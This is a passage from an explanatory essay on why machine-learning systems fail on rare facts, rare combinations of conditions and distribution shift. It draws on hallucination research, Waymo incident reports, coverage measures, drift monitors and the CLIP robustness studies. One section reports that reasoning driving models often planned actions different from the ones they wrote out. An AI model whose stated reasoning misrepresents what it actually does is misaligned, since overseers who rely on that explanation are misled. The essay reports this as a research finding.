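Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only if it's more than 75% sure. With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. But without the safeguard, all four models scored worse under the stricter rules than a model that never answered, so they were badly overconfident even when the question included the penalty for a mistake. Real users also seldom say how sure they want a chatbot to be.

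Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they aren't much more likely to abstain when they don't have the answer. GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026 by correctly answering 57% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis. According to the blog Live in the Future, its hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. That rate covers only the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to a little under 39% of all the questions and seldom abstained.

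Search can considerably reduce these errors for facts that someone has published. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies that found this, but they stress that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. OpenAI adds in its summary that accuracy will never reach 100%, however much a model searches or reasons, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. A model with search still needs to recognise those questions.

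### How many examples a concept needs

The singleton theorems concern facts that are absent from a model's training data, but models are also unreliable on facts that appear there only a few times. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues counted how many documents in a model's training data mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Its accuracy therefore rose by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents.

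To check that the documents themselves made the difference, the researchers retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to some questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell. Larger models did better, but the researchers estimated that a model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest facts. Giving a model relevant documents to read along with the question worked much better.

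Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern for images in 2024. They examined 34 models trained on captioned pictures and counted how often some 4,000 concepts appeared in the training data. Each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by a given factor, performance on it rose by about the same amount, so steady improvement required exponentially more examples. The models mostly did well on concepts that appeared often in their training data, although people often described them as recognising things without having been trained on them.

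If these patterns hold, making a dataset ten times larger improves a model's knowledge of every fact already in it by a similar amount, and adds many new facts that appear only once or twice. A developer who needs a particular rare fact would do better to collect documents about it or let the model look it up. Rare combinations of circumstances are harder to collect because there are many more of them.

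Later models score higher overall. The best SimpleQA score in the original 2024 paper was about 43%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71% a year later. SimpleQA doesn't sort its questions by how often the answers occur in the training data, so this improvement doesn't show that frequency has stopped mattering. Sorting them would require access to that data, which the companies behind the strongest models don't publish.

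## Boundary conditions and rare combinations of circumstances

Looking up published information can help a model with rare facts, but it helps less with a rare combination of circumstances, which may never have occurred before even though each circumstance is familiar. Suppose the pharmacy extends its software to flag dangerous doses. For one drug, the limit is 40 mg a day for most adults but 20 mg for people with failing kidneys, so a daily dose of 30 mg is fine for one patient and dangerous for another. This is a boundary condition, a case at the edge of what a system is designed for, where the right action changes or an assumption stops holding.

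If 1% of the patients have failing kidneys and 2% of their prescriptions fall between the two limits, a representative sample of 100,000 prescriptions contains about 20 such cases. A model that ignored kidney function would get all 20 wrong, but they would add only 0.02 percentage points to its measured error. Representative sampling is right for estimating the average error, but it takes no account of how difficult a case is or how much harm a mistake would do.

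Driving data are similarly lopsided. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, estimate that going straight and making ordinary turns account for about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. A simple rule, such as following the car ahead at a safe distance, works in most scenes. Jeon, Kim and colleagues point out in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) that it can fail critically in the rare scenes where it is unsafe.

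### Counting the combinations

Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness, roadworks and a cyclist nearby, form 190 pairs. Each pair has four settings (both present, both absent, or either one alone), which makes 760 pairwise settings. The 1,140 groups of three have eight settings each, or 9,120 in all. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings of all twenty conditions together.

Most datasets contain few cases in which several rare conditions coincide. If three independent conditions are each present 1% of the time, all three coincide in one case in a million. A dataset of a million random cases then has a (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, chance of containing no such case. The table applies this calculation to twenty independent conditions, each present 1% of the time.

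| Conditions present together | Possible groups | Expected examples of each in a million cases | Chance that a million cases miss a given group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 190 | 100 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 1 | 37% |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.01 | 99% |

A million random drives would include every pair many times but miss about 420 of the groups of three and nearly all the groups of four.

Rare conditions are often not independent, because one event can cause several of them. A power cut can darken traffic lights, bring out police officers to direct traffic and jam crossroads. Suppose each of these conditions is present on 1% of trips. If they were independent, all three would coincide on one trip in a million. But if a citywide power cut causes all three on one day in a thousand, they coincide on at least one trip in a thousand, which is a thousand times as often.

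Yet a large dataset may be even more likely to miss the combination. If the developer's million trips all took place on the same 300 days, the chance that none of those days had a power cut is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, no matter how many cars were on the road. If one of them did, the dataset would contain thousands of trips from a single event, like the 600 brain recordings that came from only 30 people.

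### What developers can certify

Rick Kuhn and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, developed a measure called combinatorial coverage, which is the share of possible settings of a given number of conditions that appear in a dataset at least once. If the conditions are rain, darkness and roadworks, each present or absent, there are three pairs with four settings each, or 12 pairwise settings. Suppose a dataset contains dry daytime drives without roadworks, and drives with each of the three conditions alone. It includes 9 of the 12 settings, so its pairwise coverage is 75%, however many of these drives it contains. Adding one drive through roadworks on a rainy night would raise pairwise coverage to 100%, and three-way coverage from 4 of the 8 settings to 5.

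The idea comes from conventional software testing. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported that most of the failures they examined required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Testers can cover small combinations with few tests. Eight well-chosen cases include all 760 pairwise settings of twenty on/off conditions.

Coverage shows less about a learned model than about an ordinary program. An ordinary program that handles one rainy night with roadworks correctly will probably run the same code on the next, whereas a learned model might fail on the next because of glare on the cones. Low coverage is good evidence of a gap in the data. Even when coverage is high, it means only that the data contains the listed combinations. The model may not have learned them, and coverage doesn't account for conditions that nobody listed.

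Developers can also limit their claims to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, describes its system as Level 4 on an industry scale. A Level 4 car does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only within specified areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. With a clear domain, testers know what they have to cover and regulators can hold the company to its limits. But defining a domain doesn't guarantee that the car is safe everywhere inside it, or that the car will recognise when it has left.

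ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera films a reflection and the software mistakes it for a car. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can fix or exclude the "known unsafe" scenarios. In the "unknown unsafe" scenarios, which nobody has identified, the system would behave dangerously. Under the standard, developers search for these through analysis, testing and monitoring until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor can certify that they searched properly and that the argument is sound, but not that they found every such scenario.

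### The curse of rarity

In 2024, Liu and Feng introduced the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that safety-critical driving events are so rare that most data contain little information about them. If an event has probability p and a dataset has n independent examples, the event appears about np times, and an average over those appearances has a relative error of very roughly 1/√(np). For an event that occurs once in a million examples, reducing this error to 10% takes about 100 appearances, or 100 million examples. Training uses averages of this kind to adjust a model, so noise can hide what the model should learn from the event. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer fleet produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

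Jeon and colleagues trained driving models on increasing numbers of scenes from Waymo's public recordings and tested them in a simulator on scenes not in the training data. A model that imitated human drivers improved little after about 20,000 scenes. A model that learned by trial and error in the simulator had far fewer collisions and covered 99% of the distance to its goals.

The researchers then used simple classifiers to read a model's predictions of where nearby cars would go from its internal activity. With more data, the imitating model was less influenced by distant cars. In near-collisions, though, models often failed to register the dangerous car in time. When the researchers corrected a model's internal prediction, its planned path usually became safer, so the late predictions were probably part of the cause. Models also drove worse when the researchers removed other cars at random,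 even though this should have made driving easier. The models had apparently been using those cars as cues for what to do.

The simulator couldn't handle traffic lights or overpasses, so the researchers left out most of the original recordings. A company with far more data might see the improvement flatten later. Jeon and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies that are more favourable to scale. Naumann and colleagues examined gains from larger models and more cameras, and Baniodeh and colleagues found that scores on recorded drives agreed fairly well with scores in closed-loop simulation, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. But all these results are mostly averages over ordinary driving, so they provide little evidence about rare combinations.

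### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

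*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requested confirmation at the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

If the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from 10 a minute to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 10 minutes to reach the front. Each car is following the same procedure that, according to Waymo, worked well in smaller outages. Testing one car at one traffic light without power would not have revealed the problem, nor would a coverage measure that listed only the conditions around the car.

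Waymo paused the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so the cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders. Sending the outage information seems a sensible response to the backlog, but when cars request fewer confirmations, people have less opportunity to catch a mistake at an unusual intersection.

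### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, contains Waymo's filing and gives an unusually clear explanation.

Waymo's software had long included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road. The features were not known to have caused this before the release. The failure arose from their interaction with the new prediction method, so no amount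 of data on how earlier versions behaved near school buses would have given warning of it.

The first event Waymo knows of was on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had linked 12 citations to the fault, but no collisions. When NHTSA opened its investigation that October, it noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that earlier incidents were therefore likely. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million miles happens about twice a week.

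The problem continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no. Nobody else checked the answer, so this one mistake was enough for the car to drive past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it.

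In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but a count of citations leaves out any violation that no camera or police officer recorded.

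### Fewer crashes on average

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. Around the time of the school-bus recall, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that, by the company's own figures, Waymo's cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious ones and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. The pedestrian figure matches the "twelve times fewer" in a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Such figures depend on finding human drivers who cover comparable roads, but the differences are large.

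A system can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, one of them near a school bus, while driverless cars have 10 over the same distance, three of them near school buses. The driverless cars crash 90% less overall but three times as often near school buses. Waymo maintains that it is safer than human drivers around school buses too, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers are not a high standard, since five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin. Crash figures can't show whether Waymo is right, because none of the incidents involved a collision.

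### Collecting and generating rare events

Developers can search for rare events instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. For *nuReasoning* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues searched the driving logs of Motional, another self-driving company. A vision-language model rated the difficulty of each clip from 1 to 10, and human experts reviewed the clips that scored at least 5 and accepted about 82% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each.

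The selection rule is well suited to boundary conditions because a clip qualified only if an unusual object changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or change lanes. A strange lorry parked out of the way would not count. However, the method can find only events the fleet has already encountered, and the model that rates the clips may miss an event because it is unfamiliar. Developers also have to mix in enough ordinary driving, or the trained model may predict closed lanes too often.

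There is some evidence that selecting rare scenarios works. Jeon and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Zheng and colleagues found that adding rare scenarios improved driving models more than adding randomly chosen ones.

Simulation could supply events that no fleet has recorded, or variations on recorded ones. For example, a developer could simulate the same crossroads with every combination of rain, a police officer and a broken signal. But Zeng and Dong (2026) note in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* that purely synthetic simulators differ from real roads in ways that matter. A person or a model must also decide what to simulate, so simulation doesn't automatically reveal the unknown unsafe cases.

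Many rare events are recorded only in dashcam videos from a single forward-facing camera, but driving models usually need several views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the car's path from such a video and generates the missing views. They used the resulting clips to fine-tune Alpamayo R1, an open driving model from NVIDIA, and tested it on 53 rare events in a closed-loop simulator. The table gives the driving scores, where higher is better, and the overall collision rate.

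| Extra training data | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Overall | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.575 | 0.683 | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.659 | 0.670 | 0.733 | 0.936 | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Rare events, real views | 0.743 | 0.688 | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| Rare events, generated views | 0.747 | 0.662 | 0.717 | 0.935 | 0.748 | 0.0% |
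| The same, plus Waymo clips with generated views | 0.699 | 0.689 | 0.765 | 0.950 | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the score's rise from 0.534 to 0.748 with generated views. But random trajectories seem to account for most of that rise, since they already brought the score to 0.716. Compared with random trajectories, the generated rare events improved scores only at complex intersections and slightly lowered them for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones.

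Adding clips from Waymo's dataset improved results in those three categories but made them worse at intersections, and some collisions returned. Liu and colleagues explain that the Waymo clips include few intersections where people direct the traffic or cones mark the lanes. They conclude that rare data help when they match the kind of event the model has to handle. That is plausible, but the experiment is small. The fine-tuned models' collision rates at intersections were all 0%, 12.5% or 25%, which suggests about eight events, so a single collision would change the rate by about 12.5 percentage points.

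### Models that reason about unfamiliar situations

Nobody can collect or simulate every combination, so perhaps a model should work out what to do when it meets a new one. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A system that infers that a child may follow will slow down before any child is visible. Language models may be too slow for this, because they take time to deliberate and a car may have to react within milliseconds.

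Wagner and colleagues tested driving models on a thousand unusual scenarios, including road closures, accidents and bad weather, they had recorded over two years. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Three conventional models averaged between 2.7 and 3.5. Of four models that write out their reasoning, three averaged between 3.9 and 5.1, and the fourth only 3.1. Reasoning models therefore seem to cope better with rare events, though none of them did well.

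However, the models often planned something different from what they had written. A model might write that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, and then plan to continue straight at the same speed. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones, the stated and planned actions differed in 50% to 97% of the scenarios.

Eight of the ten models scored higher when a simple program carried out the actions they had stated in writing than when they planned the path themselves. The other two, both NVIDIA Alpamayo models, scored higher with their own planned paths and were the best planners in the test. Their scores rose slightly when the researchers hid the written reasoning from the part of the model that plans the path, so their advantage in rare situations may come from something other than the written reasoning, such as their training data. The test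 didn't simulate how other drivers would react to the planned paths.

Learning from explanations could still be useful. Huang and colleagues found that training on reasoning annotations improved a model's planning even when it no longer wrote out any reasoning. But a supervisor who relied on the written explanation to predict a car's next action would often be wrong.

### Restricting where and when the system runs

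The most direct way to deal with a situation a system can't handle is to keep the system out of it. Waymo did this after an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going. The water swept it into a creek in San Antonio. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with a high risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent fix. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles.

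This kind of restriction can prevent harm within hours and needs no new training data, but it works only if the operator knows in time that the excluded conditions have arrived. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush, and another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that its flood precautions were in place but the storm was rapid and unpredicted. By the next day, Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston as well as San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

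Temporary road closures are another boundary that moves, and a car has to recognise a recent closure itself because its map may not show it yet. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a June recall after Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

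School buses should be easier to avoid, because they run at known times. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman criticises the refusal and suggests that Waymo could also have used safety drivers or online services that track school buses. The best argument for refusing is that passengers would instead have travelled with human drivers, who crash more often than Waymo's cars if the company's figures are right. This is a strong argument against withdrawing the cars permanently, but a much weaker one against pausing them for a few hours on school days while someone checked that the fix worked.

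## When deployment differs from the training data

Pausing a system during risky hours works only if the operator knows when those hours are. Many changes are unscheduled and happen after the developer has finished collecting data. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It caused the 6-point deployment gap in the pharmacy example, when the chain took on clinics that used a new form.

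### Three kinds of shift

Suppose the pharmacy trains its dose-checking software on last year's prescriptions. If new clinics then use a different prescription form, the software's inputs change because the scans look different, but the same doses are still dangerous.

The share of each outcome changes if a large hospital switches off its own checks, which used to stop most dangerous prescriptions before they reached the pharmacy. Dangerous prescriptions look the same as before, but they now make up 4% of the prescriptions the pharmacy receives, up from 1%.

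The right answer for a scanned prescription can change even when the scan is identical. If a regulator lowers the limit for a drug from 40 mg a day to 30 mg in April, a prescription for 35 mg a day that was acceptable in March is now over the limit.

| What changes | Standard name | What stays the same | Detectable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | Covariate shift | The right answer for each input, P(y given x) | Yes |
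| The share of each outcome, P(y) | Label shift | What each outcome looks like, P(x given y) | Often, from the model's own predictions |
| The right answer, P(y given x) | Concept shift | Sometimes the inputs, P(x) | Not if the inputs stay the same |

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes label shift as leaving P(y given x) unchanged. Under the usual definition, P(y given x) can change when an input is ambiguous. For example, a smudged scan is more likely to show a dangerous dose once dangerous doses are more common.

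A developer who knows the new share can correct for this without retraining, by reweighting the model's probabilities. The odds of a dangerous dose were 1 to 99 and are now 4 to 96, which is 4.125 times as high. If the model used to give a smudged scan a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4, the corrected odds are 4.125 to 4, or a chance of about 51%.

### What a monitor can detect without labels

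A developer can check whether the inputs have changed by training a classifier to tell old scans from new ones. If the classifier beats chance on scans it wasn't trained on, the inputs differ.

When the share of each outcome changes, the software may raise flags more or less often. Suppose it flags 90% of dangerous prescriptions and 2% of safe ones. If the share of dangerous prescriptions rises from 1% to 4%, the flag rate rises from 2.9% to 5.5%, and the number of dangerous prescriptions the software misses rises from 10 to 40 in every 10,000. If p is the new share, the flag rate is 0.9p + 0.02(1 − p), so the developer can solve for p without labeling any new prescriptions. But this works only if dangerous and safe prescriptions each still look as they did before. An unfamiliar form that confuses the software could raise the flag rate just as much.

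A change in the correct answers may be undetectable from a system's inputs and outputs. After the regulator's decision, the scans, predictions and confidence scores all have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that tracks only these can't detect the change. Someone has to read the regulator's notice or check new cases.

Many changes in the inputs are also harmless, such as a new colour of paper, and staff will learn to ignore a monitor that reports all of them. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose a monitor called D3M that is meant to report only the harmful ones. It samples many slightly different versions of a model's last layer that are plausible given the training data, and measures how much their predictions differ from the model's main prediction. It records the largest disagreement on each of many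 batches of familiar data, and raises an alarm if the largest disagreement on a new batch exceeds the 90th percentile of those values.

With batches of 50 unlabelled cases, D3M detected 99% of shifts to tissue slides from another hospital, 74% of shifts to a rebuilt set of small photographs, and 69% of shifts to heart patients at other hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates fell to 89%, 40% and 38%, and the heart results varied widely between runs. D3M gave few false alarms on hospital records from 2018 onwards, where a model that predicted deaths had barely got worse. Its theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift. Because it uses only inputs, it can't detect the regulator's new limit either.

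### A bound on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a yes-or-no classifier can do on new data. For a classifier h from some class of possible classifiers,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

The error in deployment is at most the error on the training domain, plus a distance between the training and deployment domains, plus the lowest combined error that a single model can achieve on both.

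Two classifiers in the class may disagree with each other more often on old data than on new data, or less often. The distance term ½d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. It ignores differences between the domains that don't affect any classifier in the class. The term λ is the lowest sum of old-domain error and new-domain error that any single classifier in the class achieves, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

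The proof takes three steps.

1. Whenever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_new(h) is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new data.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on new data is at most their disagreement on old data plus ½d.
3. When two yes-or-no answers differ, one of them is wrong. So their disagreement on old data is at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*).

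Adding these up gives the bound, because ε_new(h*) + ε_old(h*) is λ.

The regulator's decision shows why λ matters. Suppose it changes the right answer for 3% of prescriptions while the prescriptions themselves stay the same, so the distance is zero. On those 3%, any classifier that was right before the decision is wrong after it, and vice versa, so λ is at least 3%. If λ is exactly 3% and the software's old error was 2%, the bound on its new error is 5%. The software would reach 5% if none of its old mistakes were on the affected prescriptions.

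More data from the old source can reduce the first term, ε_old(h). It can't reduce d or λ, which depend on the two populations and the class of classifiers. More old prescriptions won't change the new clinics' forms or the new limit. A richer class of classifiers might lower λ, but it can also raise d because it contains more pairs of classifiers that could disagree.

Developers can estimate d from unlabelled data, but λ requires labels from the new domain. Even estimating d well takes a lot of data. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error that grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. For a dimension of 1,000, which is tiny by modern standards, and a million unlabelled cases from each domain, that term is about 0.68, so the theorem would guarantee very little. The bound is therefore useful for showing what the error depends on, but not for forecasting it.

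A few labelled cases from the new domain can help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of adapting a spam filter trained on many people's email to a new user who has marked a few messages as spam. They minimise a weighted average of the errors on the old and new data. On a real task, judging whether reviews were favourable, an intermediate weight did better than using only old data, only new data, or equal weights for every example.

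### Rebuilding ImageNet

An upper bound doesn't show how much performance models lose in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set for ImageNet. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and giving paid workers the original labelling task.

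Every model's accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new pictures. The best model fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress at the time. The newest models lost slightly less than the older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test set, because the newest models should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test set.

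*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to how researchers had matched the two sets. They had compared the pictures by selection frequency, the share of workers who accept a picture as an example of its label. Measurements of that share are noisy, and ignoring the noise biases the comparison. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. The rebuilt test is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first seemed. It is still good evidence that a score depends on small choices in how people select test cases, even when they try to copy an existing test.

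### Accuracy on the line

Other tests use shifts that developers are likely to meet. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected examples including tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models' accuracy on familiar and shifted data. For most of the shifts they studied, the relationship between the two was close to linear, whatever the models' design, training set size or length of training.

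For the rebuilt ImageNet, Recht and colleagues had found the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model with 70% accuracy on the old test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%. More data from the old source can therefore help after a shift, though the bound doesn't guarantee it. Most of the loss would remain, because the drop between the two tests only shrinks from about 12.5 points to 11.4.

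A developer needs labelled data from the new domain to draw the line, so it can't be used to forecast the effect of a shift that nobody has sampled yet. Some shifts also don't have such a line. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for the hospital slides in WILDS and for some artificial distortions of photographs. The medical exception is unfortunate because hospitals particularly need to know how a model will do elsewhere.

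### The dispute over CLIP

In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained to match pictures from the web with their captions. It lost far less accuracy on drawings and other unusual pictures than models trained on ImageNet did. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested several explanations and concluded that the choice of training data was by far the most important, and that the size of the dataset, the captions and the training objective contributed little or nothing.

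That result had two possible explanations. Varied pictures might have taught CLIP what a dog looks like in any style, or the web data might have contained plenty of drawings of dogs, in which case the tests measured no real shift. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) supported the first explanation. It reported that models retrained without the pictures that closely resembled the test pictures did almost as well as before.

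But removing near-copies of particular drawings leaves other drawings in the data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings. They found that at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million pictures were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. In the pruned dataset from the 2023 study, at least 6.4% of the pictures were still renditions. CLIP did markedly worse on renditions when they trained it on 57 million pictures that were all photographs. They conclude that web-scale data create an illusion of generalisation.

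Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on different mixtures of styles while keeping the amount of data similar, and tested them on sketches of certain objects. The models chose from a fixed list of answers that also included other objects.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the test sketches |
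|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and several other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects on the list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of objects not on the list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Both sides of the dispute seem partly right. Training on paintings and clip art raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points without any sketches in the training data, so the model did generalise to a new style. Training on sketches of the right objects added another 14 to 16 points. More varied training images hardly helped with very crude doodles, apparently because such doodles have too little in common with the other styles.

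Surprisingly, the third row shows that adding some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising the rest. Kempf and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a hundred objects, the model can learn to choose among those hundred whenever it sees a sketch. The fourth row supports this explanation, since sketches of objects that could never be the answer did help. A developer who fills a coverage gap with the easiest examples to get may run into the same problem.

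More recent work suggests that unfamiliar cases remain difficult. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) made CLIP forget certain styles, to imitate styles it had never seen, and argues that current tests may overstate its robustness. *OODBench* (2026) tested large models that handle both pictures and text. Unfamiliar cases lowered the models' scores by fairly similar amounts, while the drop on cases that were merely hard varied much more between models. Choosing a different model might therefore help a buyer avoid errors on some hard cases, but probably not on unfamiliar ones. However, the comparison seems to rest on only nine models.

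A random split can hide errors that appear when driving scenes differ from the training data. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict where road users would go, using about 45,000 recorded scenes. With a random split, the average error was less than 1% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. In another version, they withheld from training the 15% of scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, and removed those road users before testing. The right prediction should have stayed the same, but the error rose by about 20%. The rate of predicted collisions fell, perhaps because the scenes contained fewer road users.

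### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding a new source of data to address a shift can make a model less accurate. In *When More is Less*, Compton and Zhang (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels to compare models trained on one hospital's data with models trained on two hospitals' data. They measured each model's accuracy for the group of patients it served worst. In 43% of the settings, this accuracy was lower for the model trained on two hospitals' data, even though its training data were more like the test data.

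The cause was a false clue. Suppose 60% of hospital A's X-rays show pneumonia and 10% of hospital B's do. The odds of pneumonia are 13.5 times as high at A. If A's machine leaves a mark in the corner of each image, a model trained on both hospitals' images can improve its training score by recognising the mark. With data from A alone, the mark is on every image, so it is useless as a clue and the model has to rely on the lungs. Liu and He found in 2024 that neural networks are very good at recognising which dataset an image came from.

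Tan and colleagues describe what happens when the relationship between data source and outcome changes after training. In one example, two sites supply clinical notes for a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse. One site had deliberately collected notes with many such mentions. If that site switches to sending its ordinary notes while the other site stays the same, the model overestimates substance abuse at the site that switched.

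A developer can balance the training data so that each outcome is equally common in every source. Tan and colleagues found this simple method hard to beat, but Compton and Zhang report that it doesn't always work. The method also requires a record of where each example came from.

### Moving a certificate to new conditions

Some systems come with a statistical guarantee about their errors. A selective predictor, for example, answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. With a fresh labelled sample, a developer can certify that, say, at least 90% of its answers are right. This guarantee assumes that the cases in deployment come from the same distribution as the sample.

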